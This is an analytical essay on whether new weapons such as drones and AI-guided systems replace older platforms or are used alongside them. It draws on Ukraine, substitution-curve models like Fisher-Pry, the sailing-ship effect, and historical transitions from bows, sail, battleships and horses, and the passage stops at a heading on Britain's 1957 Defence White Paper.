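# Do new weapons replace old ones or add to them? Military technology adoption and the pace of AI-enabled weapons deployment

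## What counts as replacing a weapon, and what counts as adding one?

Armed forces have always taken up new weapons, but what happened to the older ones has varied. Aircraft carriers ended the battleship's dominance at sea. Machine guns made massed charges suicidal, but infantry survived by spreading out, and every army still has infantry. Analysts study both cases as military technology adoption, meaning a force's decision to acquire a weapon and its first use of it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have focused mostly on drones, uncrewed vehicles that the Russian and Ukrainian armies now use by the thousand every day to scout, drop explosives and crash into targets. Some writers expect drones, and the AI-guided weapons that may follow them, to replace tanks, crewed aircraft and large warships, while others expect all of these to be used alongside each other.

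Whether a force replaces old weapons or adds to them matters for predicting how fast AI-enabled weapons will spread. A force that replaces a weapon can move the old weapon's money and crews to the new one, while a force that keeps both must find additional money and crews or delay adoption.

Substitution means that a new weapon takes over a task, such as destroying vehicles, scouting or holding ground, and the old weapon's use or numbers fall as a result. Accumulation means that a force adds the new weapon while the old one stays in use at a similar or higher level. A complement is a weapon that makes another more useful, as when a scout drone finds targets for a gun. Complements tend to lead to accumulation, because a gun that hits more often is worth keeping. But they can also reduce the number of guns a force needs for the same work.

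Military writers have an older pair of terms, "supplementary" and "complementary", that can confuse newcomers. The historian Jonathan House, whom Richard Ganske quoted in The Strategy Bridge in 2014, calls arms supplementary when they add similar effects to one another, and complementary when they combine different effects to leave the enemy with a dilemma. Two batteries shelling the same trench are supplementary. A battery and a drone are complementary if the battery pins infantry in the trench while the drone drops grenades into it. Ganske, a US Air Force officer, uses "supplementary" to mean replacement, which House does not.

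### Four ways of counting

Whether an old weapon has declined depends on what one measures. The usual measures are inventory (how many a force holds), use (how often the force fires or flies them), task share (the fraction of a task, such as inflicting casualties, that one kind of weapon does) and budget. These can move in different directions in the same year.

A hypothetical force makes 100 artillery strikes a year. It buys drones, and the next year it makes 100 artillery strikes and 300 drone strikes. Artillery's task share has fallen from 100% to 25% (100 of 400 strikes), and a journalist could accurately report that drones make three quarters of the strikes. But the drones haven't replaced any artillery strikes, because the force still makes as many of those as before.

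If the force instead needs only 100 strikes a year in total and drones make 75 of them, artillery's share is again 25%, but this time drones have taken over three quarters of its work.

| | Before drones | Drones added | Drones in place of guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery strikes a year | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Drone strikes a year | 0 | 300 | 75 |
| Artillery's task share | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Guns held | 50 | 50 | 50 |
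| New guns ordered | 5 | 5 | 0 |

We can tell whether a new weapon will replace guns or add to them by looking at how much the guns are used and whether new ones are ordered. We can't tell from the share of tasks each weapon performs, or from the number of guns, because nobody has scrapped any yet.

Even a count of use can mislead, because a new weapon replaces an old one only if it causes the old one to be used less than it otherwise would have been. If the war had grown and the force would have made 200 artillery strikes without drones, then a steady count of 100 means drones replaced the other 100. If artillery fell to 25 strikes because the shells ran out, the drones filled a gap without displacing artillery. The gunners may return to their old rate when shells arrive, though the drones may stay in use too. Drones partly filled such a gap early in the war in Ukraine. The Irregular Warfare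 Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* describes the drones of that period as "ad hoc substitutes for artillery and airpower", though it adds that they have since grown into something much larger.

In *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, T.X. Hammes (2025) argues for moving US military spending from crewed ships and aircraft to missiles and drones. His figures show how much the answer can differ depending on whether replacement is measured by spending, inventory or use. By his count, if the US Navy ordered no more Ford-class carriers after the fourth, its fleet would not drop below 10 carriers until after 2038, and four would still be in service in 2072. Replacement could therefore be complete in the budget but barely visible in the inventory for a decade. On spending, he cites a Politico estimate from August 2025 that the Pentagon was putting about $500 million into drones, or 0.05% of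 its budget; by that measure, replacement had hardly begun. On use, he notes that Ukraine and Russia each planned to build more than four million drones in 2025 while still firing hundreds of thousands of artillery rounds. He gives no period for the rounds, so the figure shows that artillery is still in use but not whether its rate of fire has dropped.

Another weakness of task share is that somebody must decide which weapon gets the credit. Layton Mandle (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, cites reports that most strikes by FPV drones in Ukraine hit armoured vehicles that mines or anti-tank missiles had already stopped. (FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small and cheap, and their pilots see through the drone's camera.) The drone gets the credit if the last hit counts, but the mine or missile gets it if the hit that stopped the vehicle counts. Mandle's article is dated August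 2026 but looks ahead to peace talks in 2025, so these reports are probably a good deal older than the date suggests.

### Platform, task and person

A platform is a vehicle, ship, aircraft or gun that carries weapons or sensors. People who talk about replacing the warship or the fighter may mean a different platform for the same task, a different way of doing that task, or an uncrewed version of the same machine.

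Hammes proposes a new platform for existing missiles. The Navy would buy five-year-old container ships for about $40 million each, spend $10 million converting each one, and load it with $80 million worth of missiles in standard containers. Each ship would carry 40 Tomahawk cruise missiles and cost about $130 million, roughly one-eighth of the projected price of a Constellation-class frigate. Sailors would still launch missiles from the sea, and only the hull would differ. This remains a proposal, and unlike a frigate, the converted ship would not hunt submarines.

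The Black Sea is the usual example of a task passing from one weapon to another. In *Economy, Autonomy, and Rethinking the Military* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CEPA (Center for European Policy Analysis), James Hasik wrote that drone boats and coastal missiles had largely cleared the sea of capital ships. Keeping enemy warships off a coast was traditionally a navy's job, and Ukraine did it with almost no navy. Because Ukraine had hardly any fleet to shrink, counting its ships would not show the change. Drones also share the credit with an older weapon, the anti-ship missile, two of which sank the Russian flagship *Moskva* in 2022. A 2026 Hoover Institution essay argues that drones can deny a stretch of water to an enemy but cannot by themselves make it safe for one's own shipping. Whether drones replaced warships there therefore depends on which of those two jobs is meant.

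The Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine *Excalibur* replaces only a submarine's onboard crew, since it still does a submarine's work. Hammes reports that it patrolled off Plymouth under the control of operators in Australia.

Removing the crew does not necessarily make a machine cheap. Wilson Beaver (2025), in *Drones Don't Render Traditional Weaponry Obsolete*, points out that the F-35 fighter is expensive because of its engine, electronics, stealth materials and size, and that a drone able to do everything an F-35 does would cost about as much. That is correct, but it assumes that the drone must do everything an F-35 does, which advocates of cheap drones deny. *Looking back to look forward*, a historical study of autonomous systems, attributes part of the gain from removing the crew to politics, because a government can send a machine where it would hesitate to send people. The Pentagon therefore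 uses the word "attritable" for a system cheap enough that its loss in combat is acceptable.

In their 2024 paper *Empowering the Edge*, the retired generals Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan observe that many uncrewed systems still need at least one operator each, and often more, an arrangement they call expensive, hard to staff and tactically vulnerable.

### Drones are not all AI weapons

An "uncrewed system" is any air, ground or sea vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person pilots it remotely or software does. The word "drone" therefore doesn't specify how much the machine decides.

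A person remotely pilots an ordinary FPV drone throughout its flight, and the attack usually fails if jamming cuts the radio link. A one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target, may instead navigate automatically to a place that a person chose. The Iranian Shahed-136 typically flies to coordinates that people enter before launch. China's Sunflower, which Hammes describes as an improved Shahed, can also navigate without satellite signals by matching the ground below against stored images.

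Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. It lets the drone finish an attack after the link fails, which is useful in a war where, as Hinote and Ryan describe, Russian units learned to cut drones off from their operators. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after launch without further human action. In some designs that are close to fully autonomous, the machine proposes a target and a person approves the shot. Mandle groups these with remotely piloted drones because a human still decides. He argues that drones will not replace soldiers unless armies adopt full autonomy, which would remove both the radio link and the shortage of operators. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09, which he quotes, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but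 that wording does not specify how much autonomy is allowed.

Armies also use AI in decision-support systems, which help people find, rank or approve targets but are not weapons because they do not fire anything. One example is Ukraine's GIS Arta, a phone app that checks reported targets and suggests ways to engage them according to the commander's priorities.

Hardware alone does not settle which degree applies. Russia's Lancet, a one-way attack drone, carries smuggled Nvidia processors for autonomous targeting, according to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a Gepard anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region after scout drones had sent back its coordinates. The strike is a good example of a complement because other drones found the gun, but the account does not show how much the Lancet's own software did in the final seconds. Counting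 the weapons that choose their own targets in combat is a separate task from counting drones, and a much harder one.

### The dispute

Noah Smith makes the boldest claim of replacement in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026), arguing that drones are so cheap to mass-produce that they can overwhelm any costlier system. Azhnyuk, the entrepreneur he interviews, says a drone costs about $500 and repeats a manufacturer's boast that one day's output would be more than enough to destroy every tank that the German firm Rheinmetall builds in a year. Both men are in the drone business, and the boast leaves out how many drones fail for each tank destroyed. Without that number, nobody can work out the measure that matters, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it or loses to it.

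Hasik bases his argument on labour as well as price. Low birth rates leave NATO countries short of soldiers, and he thinks that fighting on with expensive, heavily crewed fleets "may already be a war-losing strategy". He wants fewer large warships and aircraft squadrons. Hinote and Ryan open their paper with that passage but take a milder position. They write that drones have "supplemented" armour, artillery and infantry in Ukraine, and that drones transform war only when armies connect them to shared digital command systems and to networks of civilian and military sensors. They recommend a force with large numbers of cheap machines and a smaller number of capable crewed and uncrewed ones. Cheap machines would replace some of the expensive ones in such a force, but the two kinds would still share the tasks.

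Hammes takes a view closer to Hasik's, writing that new weapons can "augment and, for some missions, substitute" for current platforms. He would phase out crewed aircraft as drones and missiles take over deep strike and even close air support. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, former Ukrainian defence minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026) credits Ukraine with driving a change in doctrine.

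On the other side, Sandor Fabian, a former Hungarian special forces officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that drones extend combined arms (the use of infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together) without replacing any of it. Drones do not seize cities, secure supply routes or hold defensive lines. They also need operators, spare parts, communications and factories, and because so many never reach a target, a low purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of a long campaign. Beaver, of the Heritage Foundation, is more cautious than his title suggests. He is confident that drones complement other forces on land, but says it is unclear whether they will replace crewed ships and aircraft. The Hoover essay argues that it is "too early to announce the death of expensive legacy systems" and predicts that the drones' cost advantage will shrink, citing Ukrainian interceptors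 that cost about $3,000 and bring down attack drones worth more than $50,000. But another Hoover publication, *Moneyball Military*, calls for large numbers of cheap autonomous systems instead of a few big crewed platforms.

To show that drones have replaced an older weapon, advocates of replacement would have to name a task for which forces now use the old weapon less in absolute terms, and show that this is because drones do the job, not because shells or crews ran short. They would also have to show that the change lasts after the enemy adapts. House describes a recurring pattern in which a new weapon begins as a specialist's tool, briefly succeeds on its own while enthusiasts exaggerate what it can do, and finally joins the other arms once countermeasures arrive. Figures from the period of brief success would look just like replacement.

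Evidence of replacement in Ukraine may also not apply to other wars. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, published by Defense.info, summarises Michael O'Hanlon's argument that mass-produced drones have replaced artillery in the close fight there because the front barely moves. Justin Bronk writes in *Foreign Affairs* that drones proved so effective in a war where neither side controls the air or has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023. Advocates of replacement would need a second case, with a moving front or a dominant air force.

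Their opponents cannot rely on the fact that tanks and carriers are still in service, since Hammes's carrier arithmetic shows that old platforms remain for decades after a force stops wanting more. They would have to show that armies with plenty of drones still choose to buy and use the older weapon, and that it does something drones cannot at a price worth paying. Fabian's point about holding ground is sound, but it supports keeping infantry more than keeping tanks, because drones could take over the tank's role of destroying other vehicles while soldiers still hold the trench. He also overgeneralises when he says that none of gunpowder, machine guns, tanks and bombers made earlier forms of military power obsolete, since armoured knights and battleships did disappear.

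The disagreement narrows when people specify a date. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) predicts that new technologies will coexist with twentieth-century platforms in the early 2030s, and finds less consensus the further ahead one looks. Beaver thought in 2025 that many of the new systems were still 10 to 15 years from reaching units at scale. Hammes does not propose scrapping today's fleets at once. For the next few years, he and Beaver differ mainly over what to buy. Hammes would stop at four Ford-class carriers, while Beaver wants large numbers of crewed warships and combat aircraft now.

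## What decides whether a new weapon replaces an old one?

Armies often keep using a weapon long after their enemies have learned to destroy it. Davis (2025), a US Army special operations colonel writing in the Army War College's journal, concludes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that armies replace a platform when they find a better one. Davis points out that the US Army moved the heavy cavalry's job from horses to tanks because tanks did it better, not because machine guns could kill horses.

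### Tasks, cost and countermeasures

Most weapons do several jobs, and a new weapon rarely does all of them. Cheap drones can find a vehicle and hit its weak points, but Davis notes that few could lift a 155 mm artillery shell and that they can't match artillery's destructive force.

How far the older weapon declines then depends partly on whether its jobs arise at the same time. Suppose a force needs 50 guns to destroy vehicles and 40 to keep enemy infantry under cover. If the jobs arise at different times, the force can use the same 50 guns for both, and drones that take over all the vehicle work let it give up only 10. If the jobs arise at the same time, the force needs 90 guns, and the drones let it give up 50.

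Cost also matters, and it is best measured per success, as the price of one shot divided by the chance that it works. Davis estimates that the price of one Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, buys more than 130 FPV drones. If one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successful strikes. Davis counts only the purchase price, not operators or their training, and he treats a drone's hit as equal to a missile's. Drones would still be the better buy after considerable correction on both points, but this depends heavily on their success rate. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the 130 drones would yield 1.3 hits, and a missile that always hit would be nearly as good a buy.

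A cost comparison also has to be between weapons that could do the same job. Davis compares the US Navy's SM-3 interceptor, which costs more than $15 million, with Houthi drones that cost $2,000 to $20,000, a ratio of at least 750 to 1. But the SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, so the ratio is a poor guide to the price of stopping a drone.

Enemies try to lower a new weapon's success rate. In Ukraine, according to Davis, each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. Drone makers responded to jamming with relay drones and spools of fibre-optic cable that carry the signal. Davis calls this cycle of adaptation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

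A short cycle of this kind is a reason to keep the older weapon even when the new one is cheaper on average. A factory can change a drone in weeks, but an army that has disbanded its tank units needs years to rebuild them. An army that disbands them because of drones' success rate this month is assuming that the rate will hold for years.

### Complements, budgets and existing stock

Some new weapons make the weapons they were expected to replace more valuable. Davis reports that drones have halved the time howitzer batteries need to answer an unplanned call for fire. Robinson warns in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that simple models of competition are misleading, because technologies probably help each other about as often as they compete.

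Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, describe a more flexible scheme, which Pistorius and Utterback borrowed from the mathematics of animal populations. Each technology's growth depends on its own numbers and on the other's. Two technologies compete if each slows the other's growth, are in symbiosis if each speeds it, and are predator and prey if one gains while the other loses. The relation can change over time. For example, a drone that begins as an artillery spotter helps the guns, but with a grenade attached it may start to hit targets the guns would otherwise have hit.

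A tight budget can lead a military either to cut its older weapons or to keep them. If a military spends its whole budget of 100 on older weapons and wants a new one that costs 20, it has to cut the old weapons by a fifth if the budget stays flat, but can keep them all if the budget rises to 120. A shortage of money can also protect the older weapon, because a military that switches has to pay for both while its crews retrain. A very cheap new weapon may not force a choice at all. The half-billion dollars that the Pentagon was putting into drones in 2025, by an estimate Hammes cites, was too little to displace any major programme.

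Long service lives slow replacement. Dattee and colleagues calculate yearly replacement purchases by dividing the number of items in use by their average life. An army with 3,000 tanks that last 40 years therefore buys 75 a year to keep its fleet the same size. If it stopped buying tanks, it would still have 2,250 after ten years. For this reason, Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, distinguishes yearly production of motor vehicles from the total number on the road.

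Combat shortens weapons' service lives. An army that loses 500 tanks in a year has to decide that year what to buy in their place, so a war can speed up a replacement that would have taken a generation in peacetime. War can also delay replacement if the army needs weapons at once and the factory already running makes tanks.

The military branches that operate an older weapon have an interest in keeping it. Davis blames the slow American response to drones partly on a sunk-cost bias in favour of old platforms, slow purchasing and an arms industry organised around expensive weapons. *On delayed technological shifts* (Filatrella, 2011) models similar resistance in civilian markets as a "memory effect", which combines users' reluctance to switch with how widespread the old technology already is.

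An army can also have sound reasons to keep an old weapon. The money it has spent on tanks is gone whatever it decides, but trained crews, depots and spare parts would be expensive to replace. The branch that controls a new weapon can also influence how it is used. Gunners who get their own drones will probably use them to find targets for the guns, whereas a separate drone service has more reason to attack targets itself.

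### The Fisher-Pry curve

Forecasters of civilian technology have a standard formula for takeovers, from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They treat an advance as a new way of meeting the same need, and assume that the percentage rate at which the newcomer's share grows is proportional to the share the old technology still holds. If f is the newcomer's share and t is time, then

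f/(1−f) = exp(2α(t−t0))

The left side is the newcomer's share divided by the old technology's share, or the odds in the newcomer's favour. The constant t0 is the time when the two shares are equal, and α sets the speed of the change. Plotted over time, f follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and then slowly again. The odds grow by the same factor every year, so two observations are enough to draw the whole curve.

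Suppose drones make 10% of a force's strikes in year 0 and 50% in year 3. The odds in year 0 are 10 to 90, or 1/9. In year 3 they are 1, so t0 is 3. The odds grow ninefold in those three years and ninefold again in the next three, reaching 9, or a 90% share, in year 6. The yearly rate 2α is (ln 9)/3, about 0.73, so the odds roughly double each year.

The formula has described some replacements well. Nakicenovic reports that steamships made up 1% of US merchant tonnage in 1819 and more than 90% by the 1920s. A Fisher-Pry curve through those two points reaches 50% around 1890, which is consistent with sailing ships dominating the fleet until the 1880s.

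For weapons, the trouble begins with the fact that f is only a share. Here are two forces with the same Fisher-Pry curve:

| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones' share of strikes, both forces | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Force A: all strikes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Force A: strikes by older weapons | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Force B: all strikes | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| Force B: strikes by older weapons | 90 | 90 | 90 |

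Force A has nearly replaced its older weapons, while Force B uses them exactly as much as before, so a forecaster needs to predict total weapon use as well as the mix of weapons. The model in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development* (Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, 1996) likewise predicts the mix of technologies but not the size of the market.

A technology's share can fall sharply while its use grows. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) expects wind's share of renewable energy to fall from 48% in 2022 to 30% in 2030 as solar grows, but the energy supplied by wind to rise from 20 to 27 exajoules.

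Fisher and Pry also assume that a takeover, once under way, will finish. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka describe Blackman's variant, which adds a ceiling F by replacing f/(1−f) with f/(F−f). If drones can do only 60% of the work, the same two observations, 10% in year 0 and 50% in year 3, lead to a share of just under 60% in year 6 instead of 90%. The two curves are close before then. With the ceiling, the share is 22% in year 1 and 38% in year 2, compared with 19% and 32% without it. Wartime strike counts are rarely accurate enough to show which curve a force is on, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling separately, by asking which tasks the new weapon can do.

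### Where the curve broke

The best-known failure is in world energy. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti extended the Fisher-Pry model to several competing fuels and found that it fitted more than a century of data. He was confident enough in the pattern to write that shocks were "reabsorbed elastically without influencing the trend".

Marchetti's forecast was badly wrong by the end of the twentieth century. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) reports that his curves gave oil 25% of the world's energy, natural gas 52% and coal 10%, while the actual shares were about 37%, 25% and 25%. The shares had been flat since the mid-1980s. Oil never fully replaced coal, either. Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* notes that coal, not oil, was the century's largest energy source.

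Modis dates the first departures to the mid-1960s. He writes that supporters of the method generally dismissed them as temporary, but that they grew. Fisher and Pry had themselves warned that some substitutions stop short because part of the market is "locked". The military equivalent would be a task that only the older weapon can do.

Both papers make the curve fit again by changing how they group the competitors. Devezas and colleagues count oil and gas as one fuel and treat energy efficiency as a competitor to fuel. Modis instead groups oil with coal, as the most polluting fuels, and again gets straight lines. Either grouping may be reasonable, but each came after the forecast had failed, which weakens the claim that the curve predicts anything. A military forecaster can also choose how to group weapons. Counting all drones as one weapon may give a smooth rise, while counting radio-controlled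 and fibre-optic drones separately may show one already replacing the other.

Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka found that research and development kept changing which American steelmaking method was most competitive, and so reversed established trends. War resembles this case more than the energy case, because each side is trying to reverse the other's trend. The usual derivation of the S-curve, which Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka set out, treats an innovation like an infection from which nobody recovers. But armies can lose the use of an innovation, for instance when jamming makes a type of drone useless.

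Modis lists wars and government decisions among the things that push a process off its curve, and both usually affect weapons. But wartime jumps in share don't always last. Nakicenovic found that the share of motor ships in the US merchant fleet rose sharply above its long-term trend during the Second World War and returned to it in the 1960s. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the war years would have expected diesel engines to spread far faster than they did.

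### The sailing-ship effect

Fisher and Pry also leave out the sailing-ship effect. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, define it as the process in which people deliberately improve an established technology because a rival has emerged. The name comes from the belief that shipbuilders greatly improved sailing ships once steamers threatened them.

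Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, model the effect as a contest between two firms, one selling the old technology and one the new. Customers choose by performance, and each firm spends on research as long as the extra sales repay it. Performance P improves each period by

γR · exp(−M/(M−P))

where R is research spending, γ is how efficiently the firm turns money into performance, and M is the highest performance the technology can physically reach. (They write the limit as PM.) When P is close to zero, the exponential term is about 0.37. Halfway to the limit it is about 0.14, and at 90% of the limit it is practically zero, so further spending buys almost nothing. The new technology starts out worse but usually has a higher limit. In their illustration it still wins, but it overtakes later, and at a higher level of performance, than it would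 have if the old firm had done nothing.

Whether this happened to actual sailing ships is disputed. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, examined shipping data and the work of maritime historians and concluded that it did not, because builders modernised sailing merchant ships before the steamship became an effective competitor.

Nine years later, he and a colleague reached a more mixed result in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022). They used the average tonnage of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914 to test whether growth in sail helped to predict later growth in steam, or the other way round. A standard linear test found no link in either direction. A non-linear test, which sorted each year's growth into five bands from very slow to very fast, found that steam's past growth helped to predict sail's but not the reverse. De Liso,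 Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam and report that the effect was real.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than the two later papers suggest. Average tonnage is a crude measure of improvement because it also rises when owners scrap their smallest ships. Damásio and Mendonça note that new hull materials made both types of ship larger, so some of the link may come from a shared cause. Their data also start in 1865, after the modernisation that Mendonça described in 2013, so the 2022 result doesn't overturn his point about what came first. It seems fair to expect that old technologies sometimes improve under threat, but not to assume it in any particular case.

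For weapons, the more useful part of this work is the limit M. An older weapon can avoid replacement only if engineers can still improve it. Davis cites the researcher Jack Watling, who found that weapons have grown rapidly more lethal while protection has improved less and less, with "smaller gains requiring ever-greater resources", as happens when a technology nears its limit. If Watling is right, heavier armour won't keep the tank from being replaced, but better sensors or its own anti-drone guns might, because those are probably much further from their limits.

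Armed forces can also start looking for a successor before the old weapon has failed. *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly* (De Liso, 2026) discusses the search for alternatives to a technology that works well and could still improve. Peacetime planners are often in this position because they have no recent battle to judge the weapon by.

### Do cheaper strikes mean more strikes?

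Davis's main economic argument supports the view that new weapons add to old ones. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines raised the demand for coal. Davis argues that armies likewise find more uses for sensors, computing and drones as they become cheaper, and so buy more of them. His example is the satellite navigation receiver, which now costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980. He expects the number of cheap drones to keep growing, and describes their relation to older platforms as "yes, and" rather than "either / or".

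Jevons's paradox occurs only when demand grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes at a price of 1 each, and the price drops to 0.25. If commanders now want 200 strikes, the bill falls from 100 to 50, which leaves money for other weapons. If they want 800, the bill rises to 200, as in the paradox. With a fixed budget, the extra 100 has to come from somewhere, and tanks and aircraft are obvious candidates for cuts. So an argument for more drones can also be an argument for fewer older weapons, if total spending on drones becomes large enough to matter.

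The comparison with coal also depends on which weapon stands in for coal. The engines Jevons described did more work with each tonne, which made coal more valuable. A scout drone similarly makes artillery shells more valuable, because each shell is more likely to hit. Jevons's argument therefore predicts that armies with plenty of drones will want more shells, provided there are enough targets worth a shell. It makes no such prediction for the Javelin, because an FPV drone does the Javelin's work itself and so competes with it, as a rival fuel competes with coal.

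Some of the extra strikes will also be ones that nobody would have made before. An army is unlikely to use an expensive missile on a single soldier, but it may well use a $500 drone. Such strikes add to the total without replacing strikes by older weapons.

A test of the argument would examine older weapons one at a time in a force that has enough old and new weapons. If the argument is right, shells fired per gun should stay level or rise as scout drones spread, while orders for portable anti-tank missiles should fall. Davis's evidence is mostly about prices and output. He notes, for example, that the United States makes 50,000 155 mm shells a month while a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones. Those figures support his forecast of more drones, but they come from two countries and do not show whether either wants fewer shells than before.

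He also writes that drones are unlikely to replace most major platforms but will probably make many of them obsolete. Both can be true because an army may have to keep a weapon that no longer does its job well if nothing else can do that job at all. It would keep losing tanks, and keep buying some, until someone built something that did the tank's work better.

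## What happened to older weapons in earlier transitions?

Four facts describe a transition between weapons: when forces first used the new weapon, when it became their main means of doing the task, when the old weapon left service, and what the old weapon was still used for. Most of the dates below come from Britain and the United States, and forces elsewhere often made the same changes earlier or later.

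### Bows, sails and battleships

English armies took up firearms in the sixteenth century, at first by hiring foreigners. Henry VIII paid Spanish and Italian soldiers to fight with the arquebus, an early kind of musket, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. By 1558 English companies in Ireland had about 50 archers and 50 arquebusiers each. A Leicestershire company of 1584 had 80 men with firearms and 40 archers. If two such different companies are comparable, archers had fallen from half of the men who shot to a third. London's part-time militia, the Trained Bands, gave up the bow in 1588, and in 1595 the authorities ruled it out for trained bands generally. The Worshipful Company of Bowyers, London's guild of bow makers, also gives 1595 as the year the longbow left military service.

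Some local defenders kept bows for longer. Sir Philip Carteret wrote in 1628 that Jersey had 3,000 able men, of whom 300 had muskets and pikes and the rest had bows, bills (hooked blades on poles) or no weapon. The men with bows probably still used them because nobody had supplied anything better.

Writers disagree about why muskets replaced bows. Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, gives the traditional explanation in *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay he wrote for The National Interest after the 1991 Gulf War. Muskets could pierce plate armour at 100 metres, and a musketeer needed little training, while a competent archer needed years. An article in The Independent credits the longbow with greater range, accuracy and rate of fire than the musket as late as Waterloo, which makes the change look stranger.

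*Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (Bow vs. Musket, 2017) draws on what its author believes to be every published English commentary on bows and muskets from the sixteenth century. It found no writer on either side who counted quick or cheap training among the advantages of firearms. Sir Roger Williams, a soldier who wrote against the bow at the time, objected to it on other grounds (Bow vs. Musket, 2015). He wrote that archers lost the strength to draw after a few months in the field, had to step out from cover to shoot, and did little harm at their maximum range of 240 to 280 yards. He admitted that bows could still be effective against horses.

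Both explanations may be partly right. Sixteenth-century writers were comparing soldiers already in the ranks, so they had little reason to mention archers' years of practice before enlisting, which English law had long tried to enforce. Williams's remark about strength also suggests that an army on campaign could keep musketeers effective more easily than archers, however much training each had needed.

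Navies gave up sail more completely than England gave up the bow. According to Krepinevich, France put steam engines and screw propellers into auxiliary ships in 1846 and launched the *Napoléon*, a fast steam-powered ship of the line, in 1851. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels* (2017) lists 38 active US Navy ships at the end of 1886. Four were sailing vessels, three of them used for training. By 1899 the only sailing vessel left was the *Severn*, which the Naval Academy used to train midshipmen. Sail lasted longer in trade because cargo could often wait for the wind, while a warship that could not move in a calm was vulnerable to one that could.

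Navies gave up the battleship more slowly. Kowner's *Passing the Baton* dates the first air attack from the sea to 5 September 1914, when aircraft from a Japanese ship bombed the German base at Qingdao. Carriers became important capital ships only after the Washington naval treaty of 1922, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*. The treaty limited battleship tonnage and let Japan and the United States each convert two unfinished battle cruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them.

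The US Navy had 39 battleships in November 1918 and 18 in July 1923, when it did not yet have a single carrier. Anyone who knew only how the story ended might credit the carrier with that fall, but peacetime budgets and the arms treaty caused it. The later counts are:

| Date | Battleships | Fleet carriers | Escort carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| December 1942 | 19 | 4 | 12 |
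| December 1943 | 21 | 19 | 35 |
| August 1945 | 23 | 28 | 71 |
| June 1946 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| June 1950 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| June 1953 | 4 | 19 | 10 |

A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) called the carrier "the most formidable surface type ship today," citing the Battle of Midway. *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific* (Hone, 2009) describes the fleet that carried the war to Japan as built around carrier task forces. Yet the Navy had more battleships at the end of the war than at the beginning. They protected the carriers with anti-aircraft guns and shelled beaches before landings.

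The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) questions the common account that Pearl Harbor suddenly proved the battleship obsolete. In *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* (2013), Thomas Hone calls it a myth that the Navy could simply replace its damaged battleships with carriers under existing doctrine. Rountree's *The Final Countdown* (2023) attributes the fleet's success to using carriers and battleships together. All three are right about the war years, when the carrier took the leading role and the battleship became its complement.

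Battleships were replaced once the war ended. Between August 1945 and June 1950 the whole fleet shrank, but battleships fell the most, from 23 to 1, while fleet carriers fell by 61% and destroyers by 64%. A few battleships returned to service during the Korean War, and the count reached zero in 1958. One served again in 1968 and 1969, during the Vietnam War, and as many as four served in the 1980s. The last left service in 1992. When battleships returned in these later periods, they mostly shelled targets on shore, and from the 1980s they also carried cruise missiles.

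### The German army's horses

Armies used trucks in large numbers during the First World War, but the German army still relied on horses in the Second. The panzer divisions that led the attack on France in 1940 had motor transport, while most infantry divisions walked, with horses pulling their guns and wagons. Krepinevich credits Germany's six-week conquest of France to better ideas and organisation, since the British and French had armoured forces of roughly the same size and quality. Germany still used hundreds of thousands of horses when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

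In the Second World War, the German army still relied heavily on horses because German factories could not build enough trucks and the country was short of fuel and rubber. The British and American armies had enough trucks and had largely stopped using horses. After the war, motor vehicles replaced horses in every industrial country's army, although some armies still keep pack animals for use in mountains.

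A shortage delayed the German army's replacement of horses with trucks, so a count of its horses in 1943 would have wrongly suggested a lasting mix of old and new. Trucks did the job better on most European roads, though horses had an advantage in the deep mud of a Russian spring or autumn.

### Britain's 1957 Defence White Paper

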